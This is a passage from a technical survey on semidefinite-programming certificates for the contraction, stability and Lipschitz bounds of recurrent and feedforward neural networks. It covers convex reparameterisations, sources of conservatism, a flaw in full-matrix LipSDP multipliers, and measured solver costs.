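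The inclusion can be understood through Euler integration. Applying an Euler step of length 1 to the continuous network gives the discrete one. If that step brings trajectories closer together, so does the continuous flow. The converse fails for the neuron with weight −5. Its continuous model contracts at rate 1, but where σ has slope 1, the discrete model multiplies every difference between trajectories by −5. Even an Euler step of length 0.5 would multiply it by −2. For a single neuron of weight W, the continuous condition for slopes between 0 and 1 allows every W < 1, while the other three firing-rate conditions require |W| < 1.

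W satisfies a firing-rate condition exactly when its transpose W' satisfies the corresponding Hopfield condition. In continuous time with slopes between 0 and 1, multiplying the firing-rate matrix on both sides by diag(P⁻¹, Λ⁻¹) produces the Hopfield matrix for W', with P⁻¹ and Λ⁻¹ as the new certificate. A user who has solved the problem for one network can therefore write down the answer for the other architecture with transposed weights, without running the solver again.

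## Which searches are convex and which are not

Certifying a trained model is a convex search, because A, B₁, C₁ and D₁₁ are known and only P and Λ are unknown. If training has to return a certified model, the weights are unknown too, and the search is no longer convex. For many models, however, a change of unknowns makes the set of certified models convex.

### With the weights fixed

The contraction LMI is affine in P and Λ, so its set of solutions is convex and any local optimum over that set is global. If the set contained a better certificate, every point on the straight line towards it would also be better, including points arbitrarily close to the supposed optimum.

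A solver can also prove that no certificate exists. For the linear model x(t+1) = Ax(t), such a proof is a nonzero matrix Z ≥ 0 with AZA' − Z ≥ 0. Given this Z, every P > 0 satisfies

trace(Z(P − A'PA)) = trace(P(Z − AZA')) ≤ 0,

whereas the left side would be positive if P − A'PA were positive definite. For the learned model x(t+1) = 1.01x(t), Z = 1 is enough. The other LMIs have proofs of the same kind, though rounding errors can leave borderline cases open.

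For a linear model, a proof of this kind means that the model is not stable. For a model with neurons, it means only that this particular LMI has no solution. Consider the network

x(t+1) = ReLU(−5x(t)).

The state cannot be negative after one step and is zero after two, so the network is stable. But in discrete time a single neuron satisfies the firing-rate condition only if |W| < 1, so the condition gives no certificate for this network.

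The LMI fails for this network because it has to cover every input and every activation function with these slopes. With a constant input of 6 inside the ReLU, the network has an equilibrium at 1, but a trajectory that starts at 0 alternates between 6 and 0 forever. The LMI should therefore fail as a test of contraction for all inputs, but its failure does not settle whether the network is stable without input.

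The LMI can also fail when the whole class is contracting, because the S-procedure gives only a sufficient condition. According to Gokhale and colleagues, the alternative requires 2ⁿ matrix inequalities for a network of n neurons. For 40 neurons, that is more than a trillion inequalities, compared with a single LMI of 80 rows.

### Finding the best rate by bisection

A single SDP can find the smallest gain bound but not the best contraction factor α, because α enters the condition through α²P, a product of two unknowns. For a fixed α the condition is an LMI, and a certificate for one α also works for every larger α. The provable factors therefore form an interval, and bisection finds its lower end by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the end. If the search starts from the interval between 0 and 1, ten LMIs are enough to locate the best factor to within 0.001.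 In continuous time the product is cP, and the same method applies. Boyd and colleagues call such problems quasiconvex and count them among those a computer can solve reliably.

The fastest provable rate is not always the most useful one. Take again A = [[0.5, 1], [0, 0.5]] and P = diag(1, p). This P proves the factor α exactly when α > 0.5 and

p ≥ α²/(α² − 0.25)².

| Factor α | Smallest p | Constant K = √p |
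|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.60 | 29.8 | 5.5 |
| 0.51 | 2,550 | 50 |

As α approaches 0.5, K grows without limit, so the bound Kαᵗ improves for late times and gets worse for early ones. A user who cares about the first few steps should fix a moderate α and then look for a P with a small K.

### Why free weights break convexity

When the weights are also unknown, the Lyapunov condition P − A'PA > 0 contains a product of the unknowns A and P, and the contraction LMI also contains the products ΛC₁ and ΛD₁₁. Revay and colleagues point out that neither the contraction condition nor the dissipativity condition is jointly convex in the weights, P, and Λ.

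Better notation alone cannot remove the difficulty, because the set of stable matrices is itself not convex. Both

[[0, 3], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [3, 0]]

are stable. The square of each is zero, so every trajectory reaches zero within two steps. Their average, [[0, 1.5], [1.5, 0]], has eigenvalues 1.5 and −1.5. On the straight line from one matrix to the other, about three quarters of the models are unstable.

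Each of the two matrices has a certificate, but no single P works for both. If p₁ and p₂ are the diagonal entries of P, a certificate for the first matrix must have p₂ > 9p₁, and one for the second must have p₁ > 9p₂. For a fixed P, the matrices A that satisfy P − A'PA > 0 form a convex set, since the condition means that A shrinks every vector in the norm that P defines. The stable matrices are the union of these sets over all P, and a union of convex sets need not be convex.

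One way to make the search convex is to fix P in advance. Revay and Manchester (2019), in *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe an earlier method that in effect sets P = I and so keeps the largest singular value of the weight matrix below 1. They show that this excludes some contracting networks, using the example of a ReLU network with weight matrix [[0.8, 1], [0, 0.8]]. The matrix's largest singular value is 1.44, but the network can be proved contracting with P = diag(1, 10).

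Non-convexity also makes it hard to repair an unstable matrix by moving it to the nearest stable one. A convex set has at most one point nearest to a given matrix, but the set of stable matrices can have more than one. For example, if distance is the sum of squared differences between entries, and eigenvalues of size 1 count as stable as long as trajectories stay bounded, then [[0, 3], [3, 0]] has two nearest stable matrices, [[0, 2.62], [0.38, 0]] and its transpose. Their midpoint is the unstable average from before.

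*Solving matrix nearness problems via Hamiltonian systems, matrix factorization, and optimization* (2022) describes the set of stable matrices as "highly nonconvex". *Efficient Learning of a Linear Dynamical System with Stability Guarantees* (2021) lists successive convex approximations, matrix differential equations and reparameterisations among the methods in use. *A Novel Schur Decomposition-Based Weight Projection Method for Stable State-Space Neural-Network Architectures* (2026) still calls a global minimum "notoriously hard" to guarantee.

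### Treating the product as the unknown

The Schur complement turned the Lyapunov condition into [[P, A'P], [PA, P]] > 0, where A appears only in the product PA. We can make this product an unknown in its own right, F = PA. The condition becomes

[[P, F'], [F, P]] > 0,

which is an LMI in P and F. Since P is invertible, A = P⁻¹F recovers the weights. The substitution loses no models, because every stable A, together with any of its certificates, corresponds to exactly one pair (P, F).

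With P = diag(1, 10) for the first matrix in the counterexample and P = diag(10, 1) for the second, F happens to equal A in both cases. Averaging the two (P, F) pairs gives P = 5.5I and F = [[0, 1.5], [1.5, 0]]. The model at the midpoint is therefore A = [[0, 0.27], [0.27, 0]], which is stable.

For a discrete-time firing-rate network with slopes between 0 and 1, the weight matrix appears only in the product ΛW. Call this product Ŵ; from here on, a hat marks weights that have absorbed another unknown. The condition becomes

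[[−α²P, Ŵ'], [Ŵ, P − 2Λ]] ≤ 0,

which is affine in P, Λ and Ŵ, and W = Λ⁻¹Ŵ. Gokhale and colleagues prove that all eight conditions for firing-rate and Hopfield networks have an equivalent LMI of this kind. For continuous-time Hopfield networks the absorbed product is PW. The equivalence holds for a fixed rate, so finding the best rate still takes bisection.

The substitution keeps every certified model but makes some other requirements harder to express. If certain connections must be absent, dividing by the diagonal matrix Λ preserves the zeros of Ŵ, but dividing by a full matrix P generally does not.

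Finding the network closest to a given W₀ means minimising |Λ⁻¹Ŵ − W₀|², which is not convex in Λ and Ŵ. The convex substitute |Ŵ − ΛW₀|² gives more weight to neurons with large multipliers. It also needs a constraint that fixes the scale, such as Λ ≥ I. Without one, the solver can shrink all the unknowns together and bring the objective close to zero without changing the network. Revay and Manchester use a substitute of this type to initialise their networks, but the problem they print does not fix the scale.

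In a feedback loop, whether the search for a gain is convex depends on where the gain appears in the weights. Gokhale and colleagues obtain LMIs for a controller gain K that acts on the full state, where the loop has weights W + BK, and for an observer gain L, where the weights are W − LC. If the controller uses only the output, the weights are W + BKC, and the problem remains non-convex because the unknown K sits between two known matrices.

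A controller with its own state offers more freedom, but setting F = PA no longer works, because A also contains the known equations of the controlled system, which a free F would alter. *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues, 2022) instead splits P and P⁻¹ into blocks for the system and the controller, and chooses new unknowns in which the condition is linear. This change of unknowns loses nothing for linear systems, but for systems with nonlinearities of their own it gives only a convex subset of the stabilising controllers.

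### The implicit form

The substitution F = PA amounts to multiplying the model equation by P, which gives Px(t+1) = Fx(t). The implicit form allows a different matrix on the left:

Ex(t+1) = Fx(t) + B̂₁w(t) + B̂₂u(t),

Λv(t) = Ĉ₁x(t) + D̂₁₁w(t) + D̂₁₂u(t),

with the biases left out. The original weights are A = E⁻¹F, B₁ = E⁻¹B̂₁, C₁ = Λ⁻¹Ĉ₁ and D₁₁ = Λ⁻¹D̂₁₁.

Start with the linear part alone. Let M > 0 be a new symmetric unknown (not the shorthand M of the earlier LMIs), and take P = E'M⁻¹E as the Lyapunov matrix. Since EA = F, the Lyapunov condition becomes

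E'M⁻¹E − F'M⁻¹F > 0.

A Schur complement can deal with the second term, but the first has the wrong sign for that. We therefore replace it with something smaller that is affine in E and M. Expanding a square gives

0 ≤ (E − M)'M⁻¹(E − M) = E'M⁻¹E − E − E' + M,

and so E + E' − M ≤ E'M⁻¹E. In one dimension this is e²/m ≥ 2e − m, which places a parabola above its tangent at e = m. It is now enough that E + E' − M − F'M⁻¹F > 0, or, by the Schur complement,

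[[E + E' − M, F'], [F, M]] > 0.

This is an LMI in E, F and M together. It also guarantees that E is invertible, because the upper-left block gives E + E' > M > 0, and a nonzero v with Ev = 0 would contradict this by making v'(E + E')v zero.

Replacing the term with a smaller one does not exclude any stable models. For any stable A with certificate P, setting E = M = P and F = PA makes the square above zero, and the LMI reduces to the original condition.

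The neurons enter as before. In the new unknowns, the slope inequality reads 2Δw'(Ĉ₁Δx + D̂₁₁Δw − ΛΔw) ≥ 0 when the inputs are equal, and its matrix is affine. The full condition of Revay and colleagues is

[[E + E' − M, −Ĉ₁', F'], [−Ĉ₁, 2Λ − D̂₁₁ − D̂₁₁', B̂₁'], [F, B̂₁, M]] > 0.

To check that it implies contraction, eliminate the last block row and column with a Schur complement and apply the bound on E'M⁻¹E. The result is the contraction LMI with P = E'M⁻¹E. For a prescribed factor α, replace M in the upper-left block with M/α². (Revay and colleagues print M/α, which bounds V by a factor α per step and so the distance only by √α.)

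The method predates its use for neural networks. *Convex Optimization In Identification Of Stable Non-Linear State Space Models* (2010) combined a stability guarantee with a convex bound on the training error. *Convex Parameterizations and Fidelity Bounds for Nonlinear Identification and Reduced-Order Modelling* (Tobenkin, Manchester and Megretski, 2017) allowed a nonlinear function of x(t+1), such as one built from polynomials, on the left side of the model equation. It also proved that the convex set contains every model in its class that a quadratic function can certify. *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2020) derived the LMI for networks with D₁₁ = 0, and recurrent equilibrium networks removed that restriction a year later.

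The extra matrix E adds no new models in Lur'e form, since setting E = M = P already covers them all. E is useful when the weights need structure, because a diagonal E gives A the same zero entries as F while M can remain a full matrix.

Treating the weights as unknowns makes the search larger. With 10 states, 192 neurons and a full D₁₁, the condition has 41,151 unknowns, compared with 247 when only P and Λ are unknown. The supply rate also becomes less flexible. S now multiplies the unknown output weights, so S and Q must be fixed in advance, with Q ≤ 0. R can still vary, so g² can remain an unknown.

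### The training loss

Training can be non-convex even when the set of models is convex. It usually minimises the simulation error, the gap between the recorded output and the model's output when it runs on its own. Each step applies the model to the result of the previous step, so the error contains high powers of the weights. Suppose the model x(t+1) = ax(t) starts at x(0) = 1 and the only measurement is x(2) = 0.25. The stable models form the interval −1 < a < 1, which is convex, but the loss (a² − 0.25)² has separate minima at a = 0.5 and a = −0.5. Both fit perfectly here, but in general some local minima are poor. Tobenkin and colleagues note that this happens even for linear models with two states.

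For models that are linear in their parameters, a convex upper bound can replace the simulation error. The bound is the largest value, over all possible state sequences, of the error plus a penalty for violating the model equations. For each fixed sequence, this expression is convex in the parameters, so its maximum over all sequences is also convex. If noise-free data come from a model in the class, the minimum of the bound is zero and the method recovers that model. With other data, the model that minimises the bound may not minimise the simulation error.

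Revay and Manchester explain that a convex constraint helps even when training keeps the original loss, because projecting weights onto the constraint set is a convex problem and a barrier term can keep training inside the set. For their 2020 networks, Revay and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the log-determinant of the LMI matrix from the loss. This barrier grows without limit as the matrix approaches singularity, and a line search shortens any step that would cross the boundary. A direct parameterisation needs neither the barrier nor the line search, but it loses the convex description of the models.

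## What the certificates prove and what they miss

A solution to a correctly derived LMI proves the property that the LMI encodes. If no solution exists, the model may still be stable, because the derivation can lose information in up to three ways. It replaces the activation function with a whole class of functions, it combines many side conditions through the S-procedure, and it considers only quadratic Lyapunov functions. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) lists the replacement of the activation function and the restriction to quadratic functions among the causes of loose bounds for feedforward networks. Small examples can isolate the effect of each.

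### Where a proof loses information

An LMI can fail to certify a stable network because it covers other activation functions as well as the network's own. For example, the network x(t+1) = ReLU(−5x(t)) is stable, but its LMI also has to cover σ(v) = v, with which the state grows fivefold in magnitude at every step.

The S-procedure can lose information even when the class contains nothing worse than the actual activation function. Take a feedforward network with one input, two ReLU neurons and three outputs:

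y = (σ(u + b₁), σ(u + b₂), σ(u + b₁) − σ(u + b₂)).

If the chords of the two neurons have slopes s₁ and s₂, the squared gain is s₁² + s₂² + (s₁ − s₂)², which is at most 2 for slopes between 0 and 1. With ReLU, the squared gain reaches 2 when the input is large enough to switch both neurons on, so the smallest valid bound on the gain is √2, about 1.41.

In the LMI, we can give both neurons the same multiplier λ, since the problem is symmetric. With a = Δw₁ + Δw₂ and d = Δw₁ − Δw₂, the condition is

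g²Δu² − 2λaΔu + (λ − 1/2)a² + (λ − 3/2)d² ≥ 0.

The last term requires λ ≥ 3/2. The other terms require g² ≥ λ²/(λ − 1/2), which is at least 2.25 when λ ≥ 3/2. The best provable bound is therefore 1.5, about 6 percent too high. The network has no state, so this gap does not come from the choice of Lyapunov function.

For the third loss, consider the continuous-time firing-rate network

dx/dt = −x + σ(Wx + u), with W = [[0, k], [−k, 0]] and k > 0.

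For k < 2, P = I and Λ = I/2 satisfy the contraction LMI. For k ≥ 2, no quadratic function works, however precisely the proof accounts for the slopes. Gokhale and colleagues show this for k = 4 by testing two cases. P, with diagonal entries p₁ and p₂, must satisfy p₂ > (k²/4)p₁ when only the first neuron responds (slopes 1 and 0), and p₁ > (k²/4)p₂ when only the second responds. Both inequalities can hold only if k < 2.

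The network itself is still contracting somewhat beyond that limit. Writing z for Δx, the fourth-degree function

z₁⁴ − z₁³z₂ + 2z₁²z₂² + z₁z₂³ + z₂⁴

falls along every pair of trajectories for k up to 2.5. At k = 4, by contrast, the network really does fail to contract. Suppose σ is ReLU and the inputs hold the first neuron on and the second off for 0.7 units of time, and then the reverse. Some differences between trajectories then grow by about 40 percent per cycle. The absence of a certificate thus reflects the restriction to quadratics at k = 2.4 and a real property of the network at k = 4, but the LMI fails in the same way in both cases.

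*Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (Harting, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general feature of LMI methods, which search for a Lyapunov function within a class fixed beforehand. Larger classes, such as polynomials, can help but require more computation.

Some conservatism is probably unavoidable. Revay and colleagues note that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a feedforward network is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no SDP whose size grows only polynomially with the network can give the exact constant for every network.

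### What "sharp" means in the contraction results

Gokhale and colleagues call their eight conditions for firing-rate and Hopfield networks "sharp". Their main theorem proves that if the LMI has a solution, the network contracts. It does not prove that every contracting network has a certificate, and the example above with k = 2.4 has none. Their widest condition is for continuous time and slopes between 0 and 1, and they describe the set of weights it allows as the largest known set that guarantees contraction.

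For symmetric weights, this condition gives the exact rate. Let μ be the largest eigenvalue of W. If 0 < μ < 1, the LMI proves contraction at rate 1 − μ. This rate is the best possible because, when all slopes equal 1, the differences satisfy dΔx/dt = (W − I)Δx, whose slowest mode decays at exactly that rate. If all the eigenvalues are negative, the LMI proves contraction at rate 1, which is also the best possible because the differences satisfy dΔx/dt = −Δx when all slopes equal 0.

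Both cases have explicit certificates. In the first case, Λ = 4μI and P has the same eigenvectors as W, with eigenvalue [2μ(1 + √(1 − ω/μ))]² for each eigenvalue ω of W. For example, a single neuron with weight 0.5 has P = 1 and Λ = 2, and contracts at rate 0.5. In the second case, P = −W and Λ = I work. For the single neuron of weight −5, this is the earlier certificate multiplied by 5.

For discrete time and slopes between −1 and 1, the LMI is equivalent to the diagonal test W'ΛW < Λ, a property known as Schur diagonal stability. The search can therefore drop the full matrix P without losing any certificate, but the equivalence does not settle whether a network that fails both tests might still contract.

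A simpler test for continuous time requires a diagonal Λ > 0 with ΛW + W'Λ < 2Λ. Passing this test is necessary for a certificate but not sufficient. For example, the network with off-diagonal weights k and −k passes for every k, because W + W' = 0 and Λ = I satisfies the inequality, but the network does not contract at k = 4.

### Using more of what is known about ReLU

ReLU has properties that a general function with slopes between 0 and 1 lacks. For every input v, its output w is at least 0, at least v, and equal to one of them. In a stability test for an equilibrium at zero, these facts can enter the LMI as side conditions, such as wᵢwⱼ ≥ 0 for any two neurons.

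The model

x(t+1) = k(σ(x(t)) − σ(−x(t))), with k > 0,

shows how much such a condition can add. With ReLU the right side is simply kx(t), so the model is stable for k < 1. The slope restriction alone proves stability only for k < 1/2, because it also allows σ(v) = v, which turns the model into x(t+1) = 2kx(t). Let w₁ and w₂ be the outputs of the two neurons. Then

x² − (w₁ − w₂)² = (x − w₁ + w₂)² + 2[w₁(x − w₁) + w₂(−x − w₂)] + 4w₁w₂.

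The square is non-negative, the slope restriction makes the bracket non-negative, and the extra condition does the same for the last term. So |x(t+1)| ≤ k|x(t)|, which proves stability for every k < 1.

Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, found all the quadratic inequalities that a bank of q ReLUs satisfies. For a fixed choice of which neurons are on, the input v and output w are both linear functions of the absolute values |vᵢ|, so a quadratic inequality in v and w becomes one in a vector without negative entries. The inequality is valid exactly when the matrix M for each on-off pattern is copositive, meaning that z'Mz ≥ 0 for every vector z without negative entries.

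Only ReLU and its mirror image, −ReLU(−v), satisfy the complete set. No quadratic inequality can separate them, because a quadratic form has the same value at (v, w) and (−v, −w). For ReLU networks, the complete set therefore removes nearly all the conservatism that comes from replacing the activation function with a class of functions.

The computation is prohibitive, though, because q neurons have 2^q patterns, about 6 × 10⁵⁷ for 192 neurons, and copositivity is itself hard to check. In practice, researchers use a subset of the inequalities and replace copositivity with a stricter condition that an SDP can handle. Vahedi Noori and colleagues did this for a small recurrent network and obtained a lower gain bound than with the usual inequalities, though they describe their examples as academic.

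Other activation functions need their own inequalities. MaxMin, which returns the larger and the smaller of two inputs, does not act on each neuron separately. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) points out that MaxMin violates the slope inequalities used for ReLU and derives replacements. For a single MaxMin pair, the complete set of quadratic constraints from Vahedi Noori and colleagues needs only two semidefinite conditions, because the function is linear on each of two half-spaces and a quadratic form that is non-negative on a half-space is non-negative everywhere.

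### The error in LipSDP

Neurons that share an activation function satisfy a further condition, which does not depend on ReLU. The points (vᵢ, wᵢ) and (vⱼ, wⱼ) lie on the same curve, so the chord between them has a slope between 0 and 1:

(wᵢ − wⱼ)((vᵢ − vⱼ) − (wᵢ − wⱼ)) ≥ 0.

*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) includes terms that couple pairs of ReLUs among the valid multipliers for a bank of ReLUs, which makes the multiplier matrix Λ full instead of diagonal.

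LipSDP, the 2019 method of Fazlyab and colleagues, applied these pair terms to differences, where they can fail, as an earlier example showed. The proof starts from the shifted function σ(z + δ) − σ(z), where z is the neuron's original input and δ is the change. This function passes through zero and keeps the slope limits. The proof then applies the pair inequality, which requires the neurons to share one function. This step is wrong because z differs from neuron to neuron, so the shifted functions differ too.

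The error can produce a badly wrong bound. Consider the network

y = σ(u + 1) − σ(u − 3).

As u rises from 0 to 1, the input of the first neuron rises from 1 to 2 and that of the second from −3 to −2. Both inputs change by 1, but the neurons' outputs change by 1 and 0, so the left side of the pair inequality for differences is −1. The network's output rises by 1, which is also its true Lipschitz constant. The LMI for one hidden layer, with W₀ = [[1], [1]] and W₁ = [1, −1], gives a false bound if Λ is the full matrix [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]. Both ΛW₀ and 2Λ − W₁'W₁ are then zero, so the LMI holds for every g, including g = 0, which would mean that the output never changes. That would be true if the two biases were equal, but the biases do not appear in the LMI. With the diagonal choice Λ = I, the same LMI gives the correct value, g = 1.

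In 2021, Revay and colleagues warned against using full-matrix multipliers. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) cites published counterexamples to the full-matrix version and avoids them by keeping the matrix diagonal.

Fazlyab and colleagues defined three variants of LipSDP, two of which remain valid. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron and LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, so both use a diagonal Λ. Their comparison of bounds for handwritten-digit classifiers used these two variants, so it is unaffected. LipSDP-Network, which couples pairs of neurons, is invalid as a certificate, although they presented it as the most accurate variant.

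With all the pair terms included, the reported bounds almost coincided with a simple lower bound, the norm of the product of the weight matrices. This agreement is weak evidence that the bounds are accurate. In the example above, the product W₁W₀ is zero, so the lower bound equals the false result.

The flawed multipliers reappear in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which restricts the full matrix to a band around the diagonal. Any off-diagonal entries still rely on the false inequality, so the method's bound is guaranteed only if the matrix is diagonal.

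Pairs of neurons can be linked in proofs about differences, but the inequality has to be weaker. Vahedi Noori and colleagues first conjectured that the diagonal multipliers already covered everything valid for differences of ReLUs. While studying examples that contradicted this, they found that

(Δv₁ − Δv₂)² + 2Δw₁Δw₂ ≥ 0.

If the two inputs change in the same direction, so do the outputs, and both terms are non-negative. If the inputs change in opposite directions, Δw₁Δw₂ is at least Δv₁Δv₂, and the left side is at least Δv₁² + Δv₂². The argument requires only that the slopes lie between 0 and 1, so it also covers tanh and pairs of neurons with different activation functions.

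The function v − σ(v) also has slopes between 0 and 1, so we may replace each Δw with Δv − Δw. In the network with three outputs, Δv₁ = Δv₂ = Δu, so the replacement gives (Δu − Δw₁)(Δu − Δw₂) ≥ 0. If we add this condition to the LMI with weight 2 and set λ = 1, every term cancels except (g² − 2)Δu². The provable bound drops from 1.5 to √2, the true value.

### Trajectories that converge to each other but not to a point

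Even a valid certificate can prove less than a user expects. An incremental LMI shows that any two trajectories approach each other, and it is tempting to conclude that they all settle at an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample with a single state:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + b + β(t)x(t).

The constant b ≠ 0 is the output of a one-neuron network with zero weight and a non-zero bias. The gain β(t) represents an uncertain component and is 0.2 at even times and 0.1 at odd times. The LMI uses only the gain's bounds, 0.1 and 0.2, and has a solution with P = 0.245, Λ = 0.533 and a multiplier of 1.418 for the uncertain component.

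The LMI's conclusion is correct, since the distance between two trajectories is multiplied by 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 every two steps. But the trajectories have no fixed point to approach, because an equilibrium would have to equal b/0.3 at even times and b/0.4 at odd times. For b = 1, every trajectory ends up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93.

Convergence follows if we also assume that at least one trajectory converges. All the others then approach the same limit, because their distance from that trajectory tends to zero. Earlier work often ensured this by assuming an equilibrium at the origin, which is restrictive for networks with biases. Without assuming that any trajectory converges, Wang and colleagues can still prove that trajectories stay bounded when there is no external input, provided that the inequality for the uncertain component also holds when summed with exponentially increasing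 weights on later steps. The gain in the example meets this condition because it satisfies its inequality at every step.

If a learned model has fixed weights, a constant input and no time-varying component, its next-state map is the same at every step. The map shrinks distances, measured with P, by a fixed factor, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it has exactly one fixed point, and every trajectory converges to it.

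## What one solve costs: operation counts and measured times

The time and memory needed to find a certificate depend mainly on the number of states. The contraction LMI for a model with 10 states and 192 neurons is a small problem with 247 unknowns, but with 1,000 states the standard method needs 2 terabytes of memory for a single matrix.

### One step of an interior-point solver

Most SDP solvers, including the commercial MOSEK and the free SeDuMi, use interior-point methods. They replace the constraint F(z) ≥ 0 with a penalty and minimise

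t c'z − log det F(z)

for a sequence of increasing values of t. The second term is a log-determinant barrier, which keeps z strictly inside the set of solutions. As t increases, the minimiser moves towards the optimum of the SDP. If F has r rows, the objective c'z at the minimiser is at most r/t above the optimum.

In the earlier two-state example, we want the smallest p for which P = diag(1, p) proves stability. The determinant of P − A'PA is 0.5625p − 1, so for a given t the solver minimises tp − log(0.5625p − 1). The minimiser is p = 16/9 + 1/t, which is 1.878 at t = 10 and 1.779 at t = 1,000. Both values give valid certificates, but the limit 16/9 does not, because P − A'PA is then singular.

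The method also needs a starting point inside the set. *A structure exploiting SDP solver for robust controller synthesis* (Gramlich, Holicki and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to find one, which is to add s times the identity to the matrix, with s large enough for the inequality to hold, and then minimise s. Once s falls below zero, the current point solves the original LMI, but if the minimum is above zero, no solution exists.

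For each t the solver takes a few Newton steps. Each step solves a linear system whose matrix H has the entries

Hᵢⱼ = trace(F⁻¹FᵢF⁻¹Fⱼ).

H has one row and one column per unknown. It is usually full even if the matrices Fᵢ consist mostly of zeros, because F⁻¹ is full. A solve typically takes a few tens of steps whatever the size of the problem, so nearly all the growth in computation comes from forming and factorising H.

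For r rows and m unknowns, Sulehman and Mu (2024), in *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs*, give the time per step as a multiple of

r³m + r²m² + m³

and the memory as a multiple of r² + m². *Parallel Optimization of Polynomials for Large-scale Problems in Stability and Control* (2017) has the same three terms and credits them to a textbook by Boyd and Vandenberghe. With a full matrix P, m is about n²/2 and r is at least n. If the number of neurons grows no faster than n, time therefore grows as n⁶ and memory as n⁴.

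The table counts 8 bytes per entry of H and m³/3 operations to factorise it, on a processor that performs 10¹¹ operations per second.

| States n | Unknowns in P | Memory for H | Time to factorise H once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,050 | 0.2 GB | 0.4 seconds |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 2 TB | 5 days |
| 4,096 | 8,390,656 | 560 TB | 62 years |

In complexity theory, an algorithm is efficient if its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. *Stability and Control of Functional Differential Equations* likewise says that SeDuMi and similar solvers handle SDPs "simply and efficiently", which is true of small problems. When the running time grows as the sixth power of the number of states, doubling the states multiplies the time by 64, and a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about three times as many states. Sulehman and Mu put the practical limit on an ordinary computer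 at a few hundred rows and a few thousand unknowns. A full P reaches 2,000 unknowns at 63 states.

Other choices can make the problem large even when n is small. If the weights are unknown too, the model with 10 states and 192 neurons has 41,151 unknowns, and H takes up 13.5 GB. Polynomial Lyapunov functions make the problem even larger. *Parallel Optimization of Polynomials for Large-scale Problems in Stability and Control* estimates that the computation for one method of finding them grows exponentially with n. For a Lyapunov function of degree 4 and a cubic model, the estimate is at least 6³ⁿ, which grows by a factor of 216 with each additional state.

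### Measured times without a state

LipSDP, a 2019 method, applies to feedforward networks, which have no state and therefore no P. Its solve times therefore show how much computation the neurons alone require. Fazlyab and colleagues, who developed the method, timed it on networks with one hidden layer, using MOSEK on a nine-core processor with 16 GB of memory.

| Neurons q | One multiplier per neuron | One multiplier per layer |
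|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.22 s | 2.85 s |
| 1,000 | 27.91 s | 17.88 s |
| 2,000 | 200.88 s | 146.09 s |
| 3,000 | 734.63 s | 473.25 s |

With one multiplier per neuron, increasing the number of neurons q sixfold made the solve take 141 times as long, so time grew roughly as q^2.8. Between 2,000 and 3,000 neurons, the exponent was 3.2.

Both exponents are far below 6 because the problem has only q + 1 unknowns, the multipliers and g², instead of about q²/2. With q + 1 unknowns, the general bound grows as q⁴. The structure of the LMI removes another factor of q. Each multiplier λᵢ appears only in the row and column of its own neuron, so the matrix Fᵢ has rank 2. After a few products of large matrices, each entry of H therefore takes only a handful of operations. The remaining work is factorising matrices with about q rows, which takes time proportional to q³. The smaller networks probably show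 a lower exponent because fixed overheads make up more of their time.

The last column of the table supports this explanation. With one multiplier for the whole layer, the SDP has two unknowns instead of 3,001, but the time at 3,000 neurons fell by only 36 percent. The solver still has to factorise a matrix with more than 3,000 rows.

If solve time kept growing as the 3.2 power of the number of neurons, a network with 10,000 neurons would take almost ten hours and one with 100,000 almost two years. Fazlyab and colleagues reached 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes, but only by cutting the network into pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds. A full matrix of multipliers, as in the invalid variant LipSDP-Network, would have 4.5 million unknowns at 3,000 neurons, and the operation count would again grow as the sixth power of the number of neurons.

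These timings are now seven years old, and later work has reduced the computation by splitting the LMI or avoiding the solver. The growth remains, and Wang and colleagues still call it the main limitation of certificates that describe every neuron of a network in a feedback loop.

### Measured times with a full P

Gramlich and colleagues timed several solvers on LMIs with a full P. They designed controllers for standard engineering models with uncertain actuators rather than for learned models, but P enters the LMIs in the same way. The table gives their results for a model of masses on a cable, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds.

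| States n | SeDuMi | MOSEK | Structured solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.604 s | 0.314 s | 0.130 s |
| 60 | 41.3 s | 10.5 s | 0.90 s |
| 120 | 2,770 s | 234 s | 2.59 s |
| 240 | not solved | 2,095 s | 19.9 s |
| 480 | not solved | not solved | 92.0 s |
| 960 | not solved | not solved | 404 s |

From 60 to 120 states, SeDuMi's time rose by a factor of 67, close to the 64 expected if time grows as the sixth power of the number of states. MOSEK's time grew more slowly, by a factor of 22 over the same range and 9 from 120 to 240 states, perhaps because it uses the processor more efficiently on large matrices. MOSEK failed at 480 states, where H alone would occupy 107 GB.

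The last column is for their own solver, which removes P from the search. In continuous time, with the multipliers fixed, a Schur complement turns the LMI into a Riccati inequality, which is quadratic in P. The corresponding equation has a largest solution P₊, and every P that satisfies the inequality also satisfies P ≤ P₊. A positive definite certificate therefore exists exactly when P₊ is positive definite. Computing P₊ takes on the order of n³ operations, and Newton's method searches only over the multipliers.

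The 2023 method can impose P > 0, which earlier solvers of this type could not. It solved a heat-flow model with 4,489 states in 8,579 seconds (about 2.4 hours). A standard solver would have had to handle 10 million unknowns and needed about 810 TB to store H.

Learned models would benefit less, because a neural model has at least one multiplier per neuron, while the test problems had only one or two in total. With q multipliers, each Newton step requires solving q(q + 3) linear matrix equations of size n, in addition to the Riccati equations. For 192 neurons with one multiplier each, that is 37,440 equations per step. The method therefore suits models with many states and few neurons.

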